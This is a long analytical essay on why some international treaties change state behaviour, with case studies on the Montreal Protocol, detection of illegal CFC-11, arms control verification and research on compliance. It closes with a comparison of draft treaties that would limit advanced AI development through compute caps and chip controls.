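Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The trade rules still give members a reason to ratify, because a member that has not accepted the limits on a chemical is treated as a non-member for trade in that chemical. In 2016 the members adopted an amendment to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

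### Why Kyoto worked less well

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a target for industrialized countries to reduce their greenhouse-gas emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. Barrett points out that such a country would also help negotiate its next target, so it could insist on a generous one and escape the penalty.

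Negotiators could not simply have added Montreal's trade ban to a climate agreement. Only a short list of products contained CFCs, but almost every traded good takes energy to make, and customs officers cannot tell how much coal was used to make a steel beam by inspecting it. Montreal's members had already given up on the much smaller task of tracing CFCs through goods made with them. Cutting fossil fuels was also far more expensive than replacing CFCs, so the cost of joining in the example above was closer to 40 than to 10.

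Kyoto also shows how side payments can go wrong. It let rich countries meet their targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones, including the destruction of HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. Barrett cites research that some factories could earn nearly twice as much from these payments as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. The Multilateral Fund avoided much of this problem by covering the cost of each change instead of paying the market value of the emissions it prevented.

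The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's binding targets with national pledges and has no trade penalty for leaving. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the United States has left it twice, most recently on 27 January 2026.

### Russia misses the 1996 deadline

Russia was the first serious test of compliance. It had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations and CFC factories, but its economy had collapsed. In 1995 it told the other members that it could not stop production by the end of the year and asked for more time.

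The members did not grant a general extension. They found that Russia would be in breach and barred it from exporting the chemicals to industrialized countries outside the former Soviet Union. They also supported international funding for its phase-out, provided it reported its progress. Russia was not eligible for the Multilateral Fund, so most of the money came from the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, and from individual governments. Russia objected strongly to the export limits but accepted the arrangement, and it stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late.

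The export limits protected other members' phase-outs from cheap Russian CFCs, which smugglers were already selling in the West, often labelled as recycled. In 1997 the members added a similar rule to the treaty. A country that cannot stop production by its deadline must stop exporting used and recycled stocks, except for destruction.

Money probably did more than the trade limits to end production, because the Russian government had admitted the breach and mainly lacked the means to fix it. The same treatment would be much less suitable for a country that was hiding its production and could afford to stop.

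### How air samples revealed illegal CFC-11

Hidden production came to light two decades later. The treaty has no inspectors, and members report their own production, imports and exports each year. According to those reports, the world had made almost no CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but shrink.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen instead. They used air measurements from remote stations run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). By their estimate, the atmosphere destroys about 1.7% of its CFC-11 each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration fell by only 0.85% a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what was lost. From mid-2015 to mid-2017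 it fell by just 0.4% a year, so emissions were apparently replacing about three-quarters. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

Changes in high-altitude winds could have slowed the decline, because they affect how quickly CFC-11 breaks down, but two other observations pointed to new emissions. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, as it would if northern factories were releasing more. And after 2012, autumn readings of CFC-11 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii had begun to rise and fall together with those of other industrial gases blown over from East Asia.

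Simulations suggested that winds could explain up to half of the calculated increase. Old foam was an unlikely source of the rest, because it would have had to leak at twice its earlier rate. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

Remote monitoring stations were too far away to show exactly where the new CFC-11 emissions came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from two closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Rigby explains in Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* that readings at these stations jumped as plumes of pollution passed overhead, and that the jumps grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no such change. The researchers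 then used weather models to trace the plumes to their source, as they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had sent undercover investigators to companies that made insulating foam. EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* says the investigators found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces using CFC-11. The air measurements had shown that a breach was likely and roughly where it was, and the investigators identified buyers of the gas.

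### China's response

The Chinese authorities already knew of some illegal production. Between 2010 and mid-2018 they had dealt with 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed 84 tonnes of it, according to China Daily. They did much more after the 2018 findings. In July 2018 the environment ministry demolished two secret factories. One was behind a seafood-processing workshop in the city of Dandong, according to a document that UNEP, the UN's environment programme, published for a meeting of the treaty's members. That factory held 145 tons of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. In the second half of the year, officials checked 1,172 companies.

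According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, the ministry disputed the 2019 study but agreed to build a monitoring network and increase penalties. By the end of that September, it had sent out 320 inspectors in two-week shifts to monitor on site every day.

Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that the world released 52,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, 18,000 tonnes less than in 2018 and about the same as before the rise. In eastern China, annual emissions dropped from about 15,000 tonnes in 2014–2017 to 5,000 in 2019. The fall preceded the pandemic, so lockdowns did not cause it. In a press release from CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test" that the treaty appeared to have passed.

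The authorities found much less illegal production than the measurements implied. Foam traps most of the gas used to make it, so production must have been several times larger than the extra emissions. The treaty's technical experts put it at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. EIA's Clare Perry told the Cooling Post that China had located only three illegal production sites, all too small to account for that amount. Researchers never found the source of much of the rest of the global rise in emissions. The new foam may contain 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out over decades.

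Detection was also slow. Emissions began to rise around 2013, but the first study appeared in May 2018, and emissions did not fall until 2019. Six years would be far too long for a treaty on nuclear material, but here there was much more time to respond, because the ozone layer takes decades to recover and a few years of extra emissions will delay its recovery only slightly.

China's quick response is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, because other members imposed no penalty. The known culprits were small private businesses. The government had little to lose by closing them, and letting them continue would have embarrassed it abroad. The Soviet government, by contrast, was hiding its own germ-weapons programme. EIA argued in 2018 that the scale of the illegal trade showed that the treaty's enforcement system was "not fit-for-purpose".

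The method of detection is more impressive. The treaty exists to keep these gases out of the air, and the stations measure the air, so a large violation shows up in their measurements. Scientists in South Korea and Japan could take these measurements without entering China or learning any Chinese secrets. This largely avoids the transparency-security trade-off, as satellites did for missile silos.

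But stations can locate emissions only in the regions they cover. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* describes an increase in another controlled gas that researchers could not trace because the regions they could monitor accounted for only about 30% of global emissions. In 2021 the European Union was leading a pilot project to find sites for an additional station, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 15 July 2021* (2021). Knowing that reports are wrong also does not always lead to a correction. According to an industry summary, EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), HFC-23 emissions in 2023 were still more than 11,000 tonnes above what countries had reported.

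### How much the treaty's design explains

The main objection to treating Montreal as a model is that the problem was unusually easy. Barrett accepts much of this. The damage from ozone loss was large and the cost of replacing CFCs was modest. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes, so they stood to gain a new market as the treaty closed the old one. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988, before the treaty had taken effect, that it would stop making CFCs.

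The United States may not have faced much of a commitment problem. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts in the original treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, even if no other country made them. The benefit estimate depends heavily on the value the agency placed on deaths avoided far in the future, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if that value were much lower.

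Still, the outcome was less certain in 1987 than the objection suggests. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again. Substitutes for many of those uses were not yet on sale, and chemical companies had less reason to invest in them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. The treaty's deadlines assured the companies of a market for substitutes, which became available partly as a result.

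The objection also fits developing countries poorly. India and China had growing industries and no lead in making substitutes, and they stayed out until the treaty offered them money. By then the trade restrictions were also taking effect, so it is hard to say whether the money or the restrictions mattered more. India's early resistance suggests that the threat of restrictions was not enough by itself. Money alone would have given other countries a reason to hold out for a better offer.

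The treaty's design therefore probably explains why the cuts became a complete phase-out, and why every member of the United Nations had ratified by 2009, better than it explains why rich countries began cutting. Getting every country to join required a trade penalty larger than the cost of compliance, which was possible only because replacing CFCs was cheap.

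## Which treaty designs have changed what states do

Nine of the agreements on weapons, nuclear material and ozone-depleting chemicals compare as follows.

| Agreement | What it limited | How others watched | Who could punish a breach | What each side could withhold | How a party could leave | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Warships | Attachés, spies and newspapers | Nobody | Its own restraint | Two years' notice (1922 treaty) | Lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice |
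| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Nobody | Its own restraint; later agreements | Six months' notice | SALT I expired in 1977; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Inspectors until 2001, then intelligence | Nobody | Its own restraint | Six months' notice | Ended in 2019, when the United States left |
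| New START, 2010 | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Satellites, data exchanges and inspectors | Nobody | Its own restraint; data and access | Three months' notice | Expired in February 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors | Security Council, subject to veto | Suppliers: nuclear trade. Others: little | Three months' notice | In force; North Korea left in 2003 |
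| Iran deal, 2015 | Uranium enrichment | IAEA inspectors | Any participant, through snapback | Iran: its limits. Others: sanctions relief | No exit clause | The United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | National intelligence | Security Council, subject to veto | Almost nothing | Three months' notice | In force, despite a huge Soviet breach |
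| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | OPCW inspectors | Members (voting rights); Security Council, subject to veto | Trade in listed chemicals | 90 days' notice | In force; members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFCs and similar chemicals | National reports and air samples | Members, by restricting trade | Trade; money for poorer countries | One year's notice, after four years | In force in every UN member state |

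The four agreements still in force are open to almost every country. The others had few parties, and most ended when they expired or one party withdrew. But how long a treaty lasts is a poor guide to how much it restrains its parties. The biological weapons ban is still in force, even though the Soviet Union violated it with a huge weapons programme. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of US and Soviet missiles before it collapsed.

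Treaty members almost never imposed formal penalties on a great power. The one clear exception is the limit that Montreal Protocol members put on Russian exports, when Russia was poor, had admitted breaching the treaty and wanted foreign money.

Breaches tended to end when others withheld something the violator still wanted. The United States refused to conclude START until the Soviets dealt with the Krasnoyarsk radar, and donors tied Russia's funding for phasing out CFCs to its progress. Good evidence achieved much less without such leverage. Russia kept its banned missile after the Americans exposed it, and investigators blamed Syria for gas attacks but could not get it punished.

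These are famous cases, and in each of them design and politics are hard to separate. A larger sample might help.

### Monitoring and penalties across many treaties

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarizes a study they and their colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. It was the first attempt to pool the statistical research on treaties of every kind. The team searched about 24,000 records, according to Poirier's interview with Nautilus, *Do International Treaties Work?*. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and 82 of these gave enough detail to combine in a meta-analysis. The work covered 53 treaties.

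The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This puts the results on one scale, but a Z-statistic also grows with the amount of data. It is therefore a better guide to whether a treaty had an effect than to how large the effect was.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable benefit overall. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child tended to have more child labour afterwards. One of the largest intended effects in the data set was a fall in child labour under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty that lowered import duties.

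A comparison of treaties outside trade and finance covered four features that negotiators can choose: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, tended to do better.

This result is weaker evidence against arms inspections than it first appears. Transparency deters a government when someone will respond to what they learn. If one government jails its critics, others have no reason to jail theirs in reply, so human rights reports often bring no response. In an arms agreement, the injured side can respond by building weapons again. Poirier told Nautilus that enforcement meant a specific consequence imposed by a court, committee or other legal authority. That definition excludes the threat of a renewed arms race, which was the main reason states kept to the missile treaties. Most of those treaties had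 only two parties, so the team would have excluded them anyway. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because a government can answer a new tariff with one of its own.

The finding about enforcement is also only a correlation. Governments may put penalties in the treaties they already care about most, and those treaties might have done well without penalties. The lack of a measurable effect doesn't prove that a treaty failed, since Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied many treaties too little to tell.

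Two other patterns are harder to interpret. Treaties negotiated by a handful of countries did better than those negotiated by hundreds, possibly because large conferences weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. The researchers suggest that negotiating itself changes behaviour, but the same pattern would appear if governments signed because they had already decided to change.

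### Easy promises and hard ones

That possibility is central to an old dispute about why states keep their treaties. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally try to comply, though they do not think anyone can prove it. They point out that Iraq had always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and that nobody knows how to weigh this against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They consider the assumption more useful than its opposite for improving compliance.

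Chayes and Chayes give several reasons why states tend to comply with treaties. Governments have limited time, so officials follow an agreed rule unless someone makes a strong case for breaking it. States also spend years fitting a treaty to their interests, and sometimes change their view of those interests along the way. Finally, breaking a promise provokes more anger than the same act would if no promise had been made. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence with no treaty in place, the United States would have made some limited military or political response. Chayes and Chayes expected a violation of the ABM Treaty to bring hostility in every area of the relationship. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was milder, though a complete defence system would surely have alarmed the Americans more.

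Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or social and economic changes that a government cannot control. Their remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They regard military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to organize and of doubtful value.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that states choose which promises to make, and may have a good record of compliance because they avoid agreements that would be hard to keep. The paper illustrates this with a school official who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and counts the wrong notes. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money.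 She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with less practice chose easier music.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits as the agreed cut gets larger. If both countries value the next period at 95% of the present one, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat to end the deal forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The punishment need not resemble the offence or seem fair, but the cheating country must lose at least as much from it as it gained by cheating.

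Several arms treaties fit this account. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. The Washington naval treaty required much more, and states violated it more. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, for instance, weighed about 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000. This example also partly supports the opposing view, because the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Downs and colleagues also cite the *Yamato*, although it broke no treaty.

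Chayes and Chayes themselves give an example of a promise that was easy to keep. Members of the International Whaling Convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

Downs and colleagues have more trouble explaining the INF Treaty and START, which required deep cuts without formal penalties. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many missiles it would have kept without the treaties. This caution is reasonable, but it risks making the theory impossible to disprove, because one can always say that a deep cut made without penalties would have happened anyway. A better answer is that their own definition of enforcement includes retaliation by the other party. Either side could have stopped destroying missiles if the other had.

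They also treat the Montreal Protocol as shallow, citing research concluding that it mostly recorded cuts countries were willing to make anyway. In 1996 this was a fair point about rich countries, but it was too early to judge developing countries, whose deadline was still years away.

The history of oil tanker rules shows why it is hard to separate the effect of easier checks from the effect of penalties. Between 1954 and 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. The rules then required separate ballast tanks, which stop seawater from mixing with oil. Port inspectors could easily check whether a ship had the tanks and the right certificate, and the port could detain a ship that did not. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine. Compliance became almost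 perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Chayes and Chayes's allies credit the easier checks, while Downs and colleagues stress the detentions. The new rule probably needed both, because inspectors could not have caught discharges in mid-ocean, and without a penalty owners would have saved money by leaving out the tanks.

Trade rules also acquired stronger enforcement as they became more demanding. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members authorized sanctions only once. When members agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they made rulings stand unless every member agreed to reject them. The snapback provision in the Iran nuclear deal later used the same idea. In December 2019, however, the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had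 blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing it.

The breaches behind the table at the start provide evidence for both sides of the dispute. Russia's missed CFC deadline and the delays in destroying chemical weapons came from practical difficulties, but Iraq's secret enrichment, the Soviet germ programme and Syria's use of sarin were deliberate. Chayes and Chayes are probably right about ordinary breaches, which rarely become famous. The deliberate ones were the most dangerous, and help with compliance would not have prevented them.

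*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to a study that stressed selection bias, argues that a treaty can attract states that already intend to comply and still restrain them afterwards. A government may sincerely want the limit when it joins, then find it awkward to leave if it later changes its mind.

Downs and colleagues suggest that negotiators might keep out states that are likely to cheat, so that the remaining members can set stricter rules and enforce them. This would fit the better record of treaties negotiated by small groups. Exclusion works for trade because the members can enjoy most of the benefits without the outsiders. It is much less useful for weapons, since the state most likely to cheat is often the one whose restraint the others most need.

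### How the technology narrows the choice

Negotiators also have fewer treaty designs to choose from for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into four groups, according to how easily observers can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use and how widely armed forces and industry use it. The data set has 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

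They judged how easily observers can tell a technology's military and civilian uses apart by looking at its physical form, how countries develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert a civilian version. They also considered a technology's cost when judging how widely it is used.

| Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Cases | What Vaynman and Volpe found |
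|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Narrowly | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, space systems before 1970 | Agreements, with a wide choice of monitoring methods |
| With difficulty | Narrowly | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope; none on hypersonic vehicles |
| Easily | Widely | 16, mostly conventional arms | Many agreements, watched from outside or through restricted inspections |
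| With difficulty | Widely | 5, including drones and cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so satellites are not enough to verify its use, and inspectors need to visit. States can accept such close inspection because reactors and enrichment plants are usually separate from the rest of their armed forces and industry, and inspectors learn little about their tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military concern. They also saw that inspections could assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

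For widely used weapons such as aircraft and artillery, governments restricted where inspectors could go. The Korean armistice of 1953 allowed inspection teams to count weapons only at named ports of entry, and the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt confined inspectors to certain zones. The INF Treaty limited states' exposure to inspection by ending it after thirteen years.

A technology can also move between groups. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, and space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change made missile limits easier to verify, whereas Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites. We cannot tell from this case which mattered more, because both happened in the same few years.

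Vaynman and Volpe expect that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian systems may look alike from outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. States would refuse, because even limited access could reveal much about other weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements on how states behave instead of what they possess. Other countries could then watch for the effects of an action without inspecting the software, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

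The forecast follows from the theory but goes beyond the cases used to test that theory. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that merely improve or form part of a weapon, such as electricity and microprocessors, and they describe AI as a similar enabling technology. Much also depends on what an agreement limits. For nuclear technology, they classified the capacity to produce bomb material rather than every use of nuclear physics, and found that states could tolerate inspections of that capacity.

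### When rivals sign

The Soviet Union and the United States failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in 1983 but succeeded in 1987, and neither treaty design nor technology explains the difference. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) attributes much of the timing to political upheaval, such as a change of leader or public unrest. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states over the same period.

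Upheaval matters in her theory because it makes rivals less sure of each other, which most scholars would expect to prevent cooperation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 4 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 6 if the rival cheats. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 1, because the state finds out early, but they also subtract 1 from its payoff whether or not the rival cheats. If the state puts the chance of cheating below 20%, it does best to sign without inspections. Between 20% and 60%, it should sign only with inspections. Above 60%, neither deal is worth the risk.

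Vaynman describes two ways that uncertainty about another state can lead to an agreement. In "risking", a state that was certain its rival would cheat becomes unsure, and may take a chance on a closely monitored agreement. In "hedging", states that used to trust each other informally begin to have doubts, so they write down their understanding and add light monitoring, such as exchanges of information. Neither route requires a state to believe that its rival has become friendly.

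The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, had far more intrusive inspections than any earlier missile agreement. That September, President Reagan's advisers had met with him to settle how much verification the treaty needed, and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had doubts about Reagan too. In late 1986 they noted that his popularity was falling, that the Iran–Contra scandal had hurt him and that his party had lost ground in Congress.

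This fits the theory well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Gorbachev wanted a deal and the Americans gradually realized it. Vaynman's argument is more useful in the many cases where outsiders cannot tell what a new leader wants, because it implies they should try negotiating before they know.

Her theory explains why states sign agreements, but not whether they will keep them. The same kind of upheaval that makes an agreement possible can later destroy it. Hassan Rouhani's election in 2013 helped make the Iran deal possible, and Donald Trump's election three years later led to the American withdrawal.

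## AI agreements so far and draft treaties on advanced AI

By late 2026 the United States and China had begun to reach understandings about AI, but the only treaties that would restrain its development were drafts written by researchers. These drafts borrow heavily from the agreements on warships, missiles, nuclear material and poison gas, including some of their weaknesses.

### What governments have promised

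At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could do serious or even catastrophic harm. They agreed to work together on understanding the risks. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to say what level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company sets its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the third summit, in Paris.

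*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, notes that many such initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only because the companies let them. The safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit include no penalty for breaking them.

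The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. Its parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report their progress to a conference of the parties. But the convention excludes national defence, lets governments exempt work that protects national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems not yet in use. It therefore has little bearing on a race between rivals.

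In 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they held a dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. That November, in Shenzhen, they reached understandings on guardrails for AI and on human involvement in military decisions. President Trump has nonetheless rejected global rules for AI.

Neither government could check much of this from outside. If an AI system damages a foreign network, the victim will notice, but if an accident stays inside a laboratory, nobody abroad will know there was anything to report. Each government can test the guardrails on the other's public models, as any customer can, but not those on models that companies and armed forces do not release. Human involvement is even harder to observe, because a missile strike looks the same from abroad whether an officer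 chose the target or only approved a list that software drew up.

The likely response to a breach is also mild. The injured government could stop sharing information or end the talks, but either step would hurt it too. This may not matter much for the incident channel, because a government whose AI system has caused an accident abroad has its own reasons to explain quickly, before the other side mistakes the accident for an attack. The understanding on military decisions has no such incentive, because a commander who thinks human approval slows him down gains by skipping it.

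### What the drafts would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of a halt into fifteen articles of treaty language. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. They suggest governments could work up to the treaty in stages, beginning with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, followed by secure channels between officials. The steps of 2026 resemble parts of those early stages. The later stages require limits and inspections, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for these did not exist.

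The draft treaty forbids members from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which model will meet that definition, so the treaty's working limits apply to things inspectors can count.

The main limit is on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. It is set by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and could use only methods from an approved list, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit was already low when Scher and colleagues proposed it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about three times the limit. People could keep using these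 models but could give them at most 10²³ operations of further training.

Within 120 days of the treaty's start, members would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This rule complements the training limits, and neither would affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one.

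More controversially, the draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they justify the ban by how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations when the treaty begins would take 10²² a little over four years later, and its developer would not have to report it. A cap on computation alone would fail in much the same way as SALT I, which froze the number of launchers while each missile came to carry more warheads.

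Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it during development, with access to their inner workings. Development could continue unless the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, in which case the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models. Other proposals set the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, and some would let only a joint international laboratory build the largest models, an exemption that Scholefield and colleagues reject.

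The conditional treaty would give up far fewer of AI's benefits, but it depends heavily on the tests. Small changes in how a tester words a question can considerably change the result, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The most sensitive tests also require security clearances, so in practice each country's institute might be the only one able to run them on that country's models. The Chinese government might not trust an American finding that an American model is safe, and the American government is at least as likely to distrust a Chinese finding about a Chinese model. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settled for limiting computation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it.

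In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar cap on training and asks how the cap should end. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The table compares the three designs.

| Term | Halt on superintelligence | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Five-year cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | Models that testers find too risky | Large training runs |
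| Who must join | United States and China first | United States and China | Assumes NATO members and China |
| How it treats outsiders | No chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | Suggests trade rules and shared benefits | Pressure to sign |
| Who judges a breach | A council, at first of the United States and China | Does not say | Does not say |
| How a party leaves | 12 months' notice, and gives up its AI chips | Lists no exit clause | Four months' notice, with reasons |

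### Chips as the price of staying out

A pause by one country would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore propose starting with the US and Chinese governments and using hardware to bring in other countries.

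Members could buy AI chips fairly freely if the chips went to monitored sites. Sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. The threat is plausible because few companies make the essential parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. The Dutch company ASML alone supplies the lithography machines needed to print those processors, and three South Korean and American firms dominate the market for the memory used in AI chips.

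MIRI argues that chips also wear out and go out of date, so a stock held outside the coalition would lose value every year. It proposes banning imports of AI services developed outside the coalition, partly to protect members' companies from competitors that spend less on safety. It also suggests encouraging countries to join by offering access to the coalition's computers for beneficial uses and helping poorer countries with the cost of monitoring. Members would forbid their citizens to do banned work anywhere, so researchers could not escape the rules by moving abroad. Members would also pay former AI developers to take up safer research.

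The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked because countries lost more by staying out than by joining. A ban on selling chips to countries outside an AI treaty should give most countries the same incentive to join. A country with no leading AI company gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence, and it would lose a great deal if it could not buy chips. Chip suppliers would also have a reason to enforce the ban, since a rival project outside the treaty would defeat the purpose of their own restraint.

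The sanction is much weaker against the United States or China. A coalition missing either country would already have failed. China is building its own chip industry, and American export controls already restrict its access to advanced chips, so the United States has carried out part of the threat. Relaxing those controls might be a better inducement, although China could keep the extra chips if the treaty collapsed.

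A country might also join to acquire equipment and then leave, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows with nuclear plants. The draft guards against this by treating factories more strictly than chips, because a chip is useful for a few years but a factory can make new ones for much longer. Even sales of chip-making equipment between members would need unanimous approval from the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

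The plan depends on Taiwan's factories, but China would be unlikely to accept Taiwan as a separate party. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement that also involves the United States, even though Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

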